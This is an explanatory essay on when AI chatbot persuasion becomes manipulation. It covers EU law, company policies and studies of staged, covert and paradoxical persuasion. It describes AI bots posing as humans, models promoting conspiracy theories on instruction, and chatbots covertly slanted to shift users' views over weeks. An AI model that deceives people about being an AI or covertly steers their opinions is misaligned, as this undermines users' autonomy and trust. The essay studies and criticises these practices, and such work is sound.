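The harm condition makes the ban much narrower than any of the four philosophical definitions. Article 5(1)(a) doesn't apply if a bot lies about being human but persuades someone of something true and harmless. It would be more likely to apply if the bot claimed to be a doctor and talked a cancer patient out of treatment. The ban probably wouldn't cover the Zurich bots, since it would be hard to show that a Reddit comment led to a harmful decision. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

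The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. They also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, in which a system is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people free to judge it. The open bot fits that description well. Lawful persuasion can appeal to emotion, so honest sympathy is allowed. Under the guidelines, a system can be manipulative even if its provider didn't intend it to be, since it can pick up manipulative techniques from its training. This position is closer to Klenk's than to that of Susser and colleagues.

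Article 50 fills part of the gap by requiring providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The impostor breaks this rule even if it does no harm. The selective bot complies because it never hides that it is an AI, and neither article prohibits its omission if it harms nobody.

### Company rules

AI companies have their own rules, which they revise often. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from using its services for manipulation, deception or political campaigning. A charity could therefore run the open bot to correct a myth about voting machines, but a party couldn't use it to win votes. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibit steering users by concealing relevant facts or emphasizing facts selectively. That would rule out the selective bot, which EU law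 might allow. But in April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, leaving the matter to rules like these.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, combines several of the philosophers' tests. Claude may change people's minds with evidence and good arguments, and may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, much as Noggle would require. It must not exploit psychological weaknesses, which resembles Sunstein's concern. The constitution also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which is close to the hidden-influence test. Claude must not mislead people with technically true statements. It may take on a persona with another name but must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The impostor and the selective bot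 would break these rules. The flooding bot is harder to classify, since all its claims could be accurate, relevant and openly made.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability thresholds for extra precautions. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, where severe harm would be the likely result. A single conversation about voting machines would fall far short of that threshold. A separate Google policy, dated December 2024, prohibits passing off AI content as solely human work in order to deceive, which covers a chatbot posing as a person.

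A company's published rules don't guarantee that its models will follow them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro promoted conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told them to, although Anthropic and Google had published rules against deceiving people.

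## Whether leading a person by small steps is manipulation

A company that checks a chatbot's replies one at a time for lies and omissions could miss persuasion that takes months. Suppose a shopkeeper opposes closing any city-centre streets to cars, and a campaign group wants her to accept closing 80 percent of them. She would dismiss the idea if the group's chatbot argued for it straight away. So the chatbot finds out what she would accept and argues only for closing the streets around the schools. Once she agrees to that, it moves on to the streets around the market. By autumn she supports closing 80 percent, which she would have called absurd in spring, even though the chatbot never argued for anything she found objectionable at the time.

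Social judgment theory suggests that leading a person by small steps could work. When the person's own position (the anchor) moves, the range of positions they find acceptable (the latitude of acceptance) should move with it and take in positions that were previously outside it.

### Ten messages from 0 towards 80

Whether small steps work better than arguing openly for 80 percent depends on how the distance between a person's view and the position argued for affects persuasion. Say the shopkeeper starts at 0 and the chatbot sends her ten messages. In the staged version, each message argues for a position 25 points above her current one. In the direct version, every message argues for 80.

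Under the discounted rule, with the same invented settings as before (*w* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.04), a message moves her most when it is 25 points from her view. Each staged message moves her about 4.6 points, so ten move her 46. The first direct message moves her only 1.6 points. Later ones move her slightly more because she has come a little closer, reaching 2.6 points for the tenth, but the total is about 21.

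Under a linear rule with *k* = 0.05, each staged message moves her a twentieth of 25 points, or 1.25 points, so ten of them move her 12.5. Ten direct messages each close a twentieth of the remaining gap, which starts at 80 points, so together they move her 80 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 32 points.

| Rule | Steps of 25 points | Arguing for 80 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted | 46 | 21 |
| Linear | 12.5 | 32 |
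| Threshold (*k* = 0.05, cutoffs at 30 and 60) | 12.5 | 0 |

Staging never beats direct argument under the linear rule, whatever the value of *k*, because arguing for a smaller change never moves her further. Under the threshold rule, only staging works, since a message 80 points from her view repels her. The evidence doesn't settle which rule applies. The results of the sleep experiment best fit something like the discounted rule, while the students in Groningen moved roughly as the linear rule predicts, and neither experiment dealt with entrenched views.

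Even where staging works better, direct argument may just take longer. Under the discounted rule, the shopkeeper would pass 46 after 18 direct messages instead of ten. In Allahverdyan and Galstyan's model, repeating the same message also eventually brings one person round to the other's view, as long as their opinions overlap at all. When the two start far apart, the second or third repetition can have more effect than the first.

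These calculations also assume that she keeps every point she moves. Suppose the chatbot sends one message every two weeks and she keeps 40 percent of her shift until the next, as people did in some studies of corrections. Under the discounted rule, she would be below 8 after the tenth staged message. A slow campaign can fail because her anchor drifts back between messages.

Researchers could test staging by giving one group ten messages in order of distance, a second group the same ten messages in random order, and a third group ten messages that all argue for 80. The second group matters most because, if it moved as far as the first, the content of the messages would explain the change and their order would add nothing.

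### A small favour before a large one

The best-known evidence for small steps concerns favours rather than opinions. In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments on the *foot-in-the-door* technique, asking for something small before asking for something large. In the first, they phoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them to let a team of men into their homes for two hours to list their household products. When this was the first request, 22 percent agreed, compared with 53 percent of women who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier.

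In the second experiment, the researchers asked people to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. About 17 percent of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had accepted a tiny sign about safe driving two weeks before. Even signing a petition to keep California beautiful raised the figure to almost half, although a different person made the second request.

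That last result doesn't fit the idea of a moving anchor very well, because a petition about scenery doesn't bring anybody closer to wanting a road safety sign. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small request start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

Later research found much smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis, found that even under the best conditions, the correlation between making a small request first and getting agreement to the large one was only 0.17. That is a difference of 17 percentage points if half of all people agree and the groups are the same size. The gap in Freedman and Fraser's first experiment was 31 points, a correlation of about 0.32. The meta-analysis also found that the technique needs a prosocial topic. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct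 replication in which the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country by 2013.

A chatbot that took someone through several steps in one sitting might do worse still. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied who made the second request and when. A small first request made people more likely to agree to a larger one, except when the same person made the larger one immediately afterwards. On a website, though, just putting the small request on an earlier page had an effect. Gueguen and Jacob (2001), in *Fund-Raising on the Web*, invited 1,008 people to a humanitarian organization's site, and those first asked to sign a petition were more likely to respond to a donation request.

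Asking in the opposite order works about as well. In the *door-in-the-face* technique, the requester first asks for something so large that almost everyone refuses, then makes the request they care about. People may then feel they owe a concession in return. *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a replication with 410 people on a campus in Cologne that reproduced the original pattern almost exactly. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy*, a meta-analysis, reports correlations of 0.14 for agreeing to the request and 0.08 for carrying it out. If both orders help a little, small steps probably have no special power.

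Agreeing to a favour also isn't the same as changing one's mind, and the closest evidence from AI is also about getting people to act. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, leading people through increasingly large commitments got many more signatures, but so did just helping them plan.

### Exaggerating a person's own view

*Paradoxical thinking* also makes use of the latitudes, but here the persuader exaggerates the person's own view until the person backs away from it. Bar-Tal, Hameiri and Halperin argue in *Paradoxical thinking as a paradigm of attitude change* that this arouses less resistance than opposing the view. Hameiri, Nabet and colleagues report in *Paradoxical Thinking as a Conflict-Resolution Intervention* that it works especially well on people who are adamant. Most of the research concerns conflicts between groups, although PsyPost's *The psychology of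 paradoxical thinking* describes a study that tried the method on attitudes to prostitution.

Hameiri, Idan and colleagues (2020), in *The Paradoxical Thinking 'Sweet Spot'*, tested how far the exaggeration should go. They had 787 Israeli Jews read a newspaper editorial in favour of health care for asylum seekers, and invited back those who disagreed with it. A week later, 201 people each read one of four versions of a reply, supposedly by a right-wing member of parliament. All four said that Israel should expel asylum seekers instead of giving them free health care. The mildest said that taking them in could harm the economy, and the harshest called them a cancer.

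| Version | Extremity (1–10) | Readers' surprise (1–6) | Readers' disagreement (1–6) | Comments that agreed but objected to the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 5% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 7% |
| 3 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 43% |

Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much the text had made them re-evaluate their beliefs. Among those who saw the issue as a core moral conviction, version 3 scored 6.7 points higher than version 1 and 9.1 points higher than version 2. It also scored 6.3 points higher than version 4, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hameiri and colleagues conclude that an exaggeration has to be extreme enough to disturb people but not so extreme that they reject it automatically.

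This is weak evidence for a sweet spot. The average rating was only 9 out of 100, so most people reported hardly any rethinking. The researchers did not measure whether participants became more favourable to asylum seekers, and no group read a neutral text. People without strong moral convictions should have responded best to a milder version, but their responses did not differ significantly between versions. Hameiri and colleagues call the study relatively underpowered.

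The method also has an ethical problem, because it seems to depend on deception. The participants thought a politician sincerely held the views they read. A reader who knew that the writer wanted them to recoil would have nobody to distance themselves from.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Both techniques come from experiments in which a researcher controls what people hear next, but a company with a popular chatbot has to wait for its users to bring up a suitable topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how having to wait affects covert persuasion.

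The researchers built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone without conditions, whenever a related subject came up. The second and third groups used the same chatbot without this slant. At the end, the second group had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

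Velez and colleagues translated their results into a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month. The covert arguments shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On their full attitude scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36.

The covert chatbot seldom had an opening to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40 percent of the people in its group never encountered the subject. When the chatbot did raise it, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But this rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose earlier chats had suggested many openings encountered the covert arguments more than twice as often as people with few openings, and were no more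 persuaded.

The gap between 1 and 21 points probably overstates how much better open persuasion is in the long run. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, when participants could also easily guess which answer the researchers wanted, but they measured the covert effect after weeks in which it could fade. They had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have lasted.

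Concealment doesn't seem to explain why the covert arguments were weak. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly slanted in favour of it. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can work when people are already discussing the subject. However, in the main experiment, people with the covert chatbot found it slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

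This experiment tests concealment and repetition rather than gradual movement away from a person's position. The chatbot took the opposing side from its first mention of basic income. Still, the results suggest a practical limit on leading someone by small steps. The covert chatbot brought up basic income about twice per person in eight weeks. At that rate, the ten messages to the shopkeeper would take about eight months, and most of the effect of the early ones might be gone before the last arrived.

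### Teaching, or a way round a refusal

If staging did work, it wouldn't necessarily be wrong, because teachers do it all the time. Suppose a physics class is sure that heavy balls fall faster than light ones. The teacher asks them to imagine two identical balls falling side by side, and they agree that the balls fall equally fast. The teacher then asks them to imagine the balls joined by a thread. It would be odd if the thread made both balls speed up, yet they are now one object that weighs twice as much. The students have reached a conclusion they would have rejected at the start, and nobody would call this manipulation. A defender could add that small steps give the shopkeeper ten chances to object instead of one.

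A critic would reply that the chatbot got round her refusal, because she agreed to each step without ever agreeing to be led the whole way. If it had asked her in spring whether she wanted to be talked into closing 80 percent of the streets, she would have said no. The chatbot could predict that answer because it had found out what she considered objectionable, and it used that information to avoid asking.

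This objection would also count against ordinary teaching and open argument. The physics students didn't agree to give up their belief either, and someone who argues openly doesn't need the listener's permission to be convincing. A better objection is about the shopkeeper's original reason. Suppose she opposed closing streets because her older customers can't walk far. A fair sequence would address this before it reached 80 percent, for instance by explaining how those customers would get to the shop, while an unfair one would keep each step small enough that she never thought of them. The thread between the two balls directly addresses the students' mistake, but the chatbot may not have addressed the shopkeeper's, if she made one.

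### Four criteria for fair staging

Suppose the campaign group's chatbot and an AI tutor on a city planning course send ten identical messages, and every fact in them is true. The tutor tells its students at the start that it will argue for an almost car-free centre, beginning with the easiest streets. At the end, it shows them all ten steps and asks which they would take back. The campaign group's chatbot presents itself as a general assistant for small businesses and brings up street closures when the shopkeeper asks about deliveries.

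One criterion is whether the persuader discloses the goal, as the tutor does and the campaigner doesn't. The physics teacher also withheld the conclusion, but that seems harmless because the students knew they were in a lesson and could expect the teacher to be leading them to one. So people may not need to know every conclusion in advance, as long as they know that someone is trying to change their mind, about what, and on whose behalf. A label saying that an AI wrote the messages wouldn't tell them this. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which such labels made messages no less persuasive, although most participants believed the labels.

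Another criterion is whether each step has its own reasons. "You have already accepted the market streets" is not a reason to close the next ones. The tutor and the campaigner send identical messages, so either both meet this criterion or both fail it. The criterion is also limited, because someone who checks the steps one at a time can find nothing wrong with any of them and still miss that the whole argument is weak. If each of ten claims has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

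It therefore helps to look at the whole sequence at once. Allahverdyan and Galstyan note that under Bayes' rule, the order in which people receive evidence generally makes no difference. Order can matter for understanding, since nobody can follow the part about the thread before picturing the two balls. But once the shopkeeper has understood all ten messages, she should be able to reread them in any order and still think they support 80 percent. If she would accept 80 only after passing through 25 and 50, then the order of the messages, and not just the reasons in them, changed her mind.

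She also has to be able to go back. Nothing stops her from changing her mind again, but she doesn't know that there has been a sequence of steps, so she has no occasion to reconsider it. If Freedman and Fraser were right that agreeing to something changes how people see themselves, she may also be reluctant to withdraw. The tutor's review at the end shows students the sequence and gives them an easy moment to reconsider it. A chatbot with a memory could do the same by reminding the shopkeeper where she stood in spring and what has changed her mind since.

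The last criterion should be whether the person would object on hearing a true and complete account of the method. The tutor could say, "I started with the school streets because they are the simplest case," and few students would mind, but the campaigner would have to say, "I started with the school streets because you would have refused the rest." Paradoxical thinking also fails if the reader has to believe that the exaggeration is sincere. The method doesn't have to keep working after the explanation. A teacher's trick question stops working once the class knows the trick, but that doesn't make it manipulative.

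How people would respond is partly an empirical question. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most studies of AI persuasion measure changes in attitude, not whether people regard the practice as legitimate. In their own experiment in the United States and Britain, they asked about legitimacy directly. But even if most people accept a practice, the shopkeeper may still mind it.

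| Criterion | Tutor | Covert campaigner |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses the goal | Yes | No |
| Gives reasons for each step | Depends on the messages | Depends on the messages |
| Lets the person go back | Yes, and invites it | Only if she happens to notice |
| Would survive being explained | Yes | Probably not |

Whether the steps are manipulative doesn't depend on the labels "tutor" and "campaigner" alone. If the tutor gave better marks to students who agreed with it, they would risk losing marks by going back on a step. If the campaign group announced its aim in spring and went over all ten steps with the shopkeeper in autumn, it would be no more manipulative than the tutor in the original example, even though it wants her vote.

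The group might lose the advantage of staging if it disclosed its aim. Once the shopkeeper knows that the chatbot is heading for 80 percent, she may judge the proposal about the school streets by its distance from 80 instead of 25, and discount it accordingly. An experiment could compare the same staged messages with and without the aim announced at the start. If they worked equally well either way, a persuader would have no excuse for hiding the aim. If they worked only when the aim was hidden, that would strongly support the critic's complaint that staging gets around people's objections instead of answering them.
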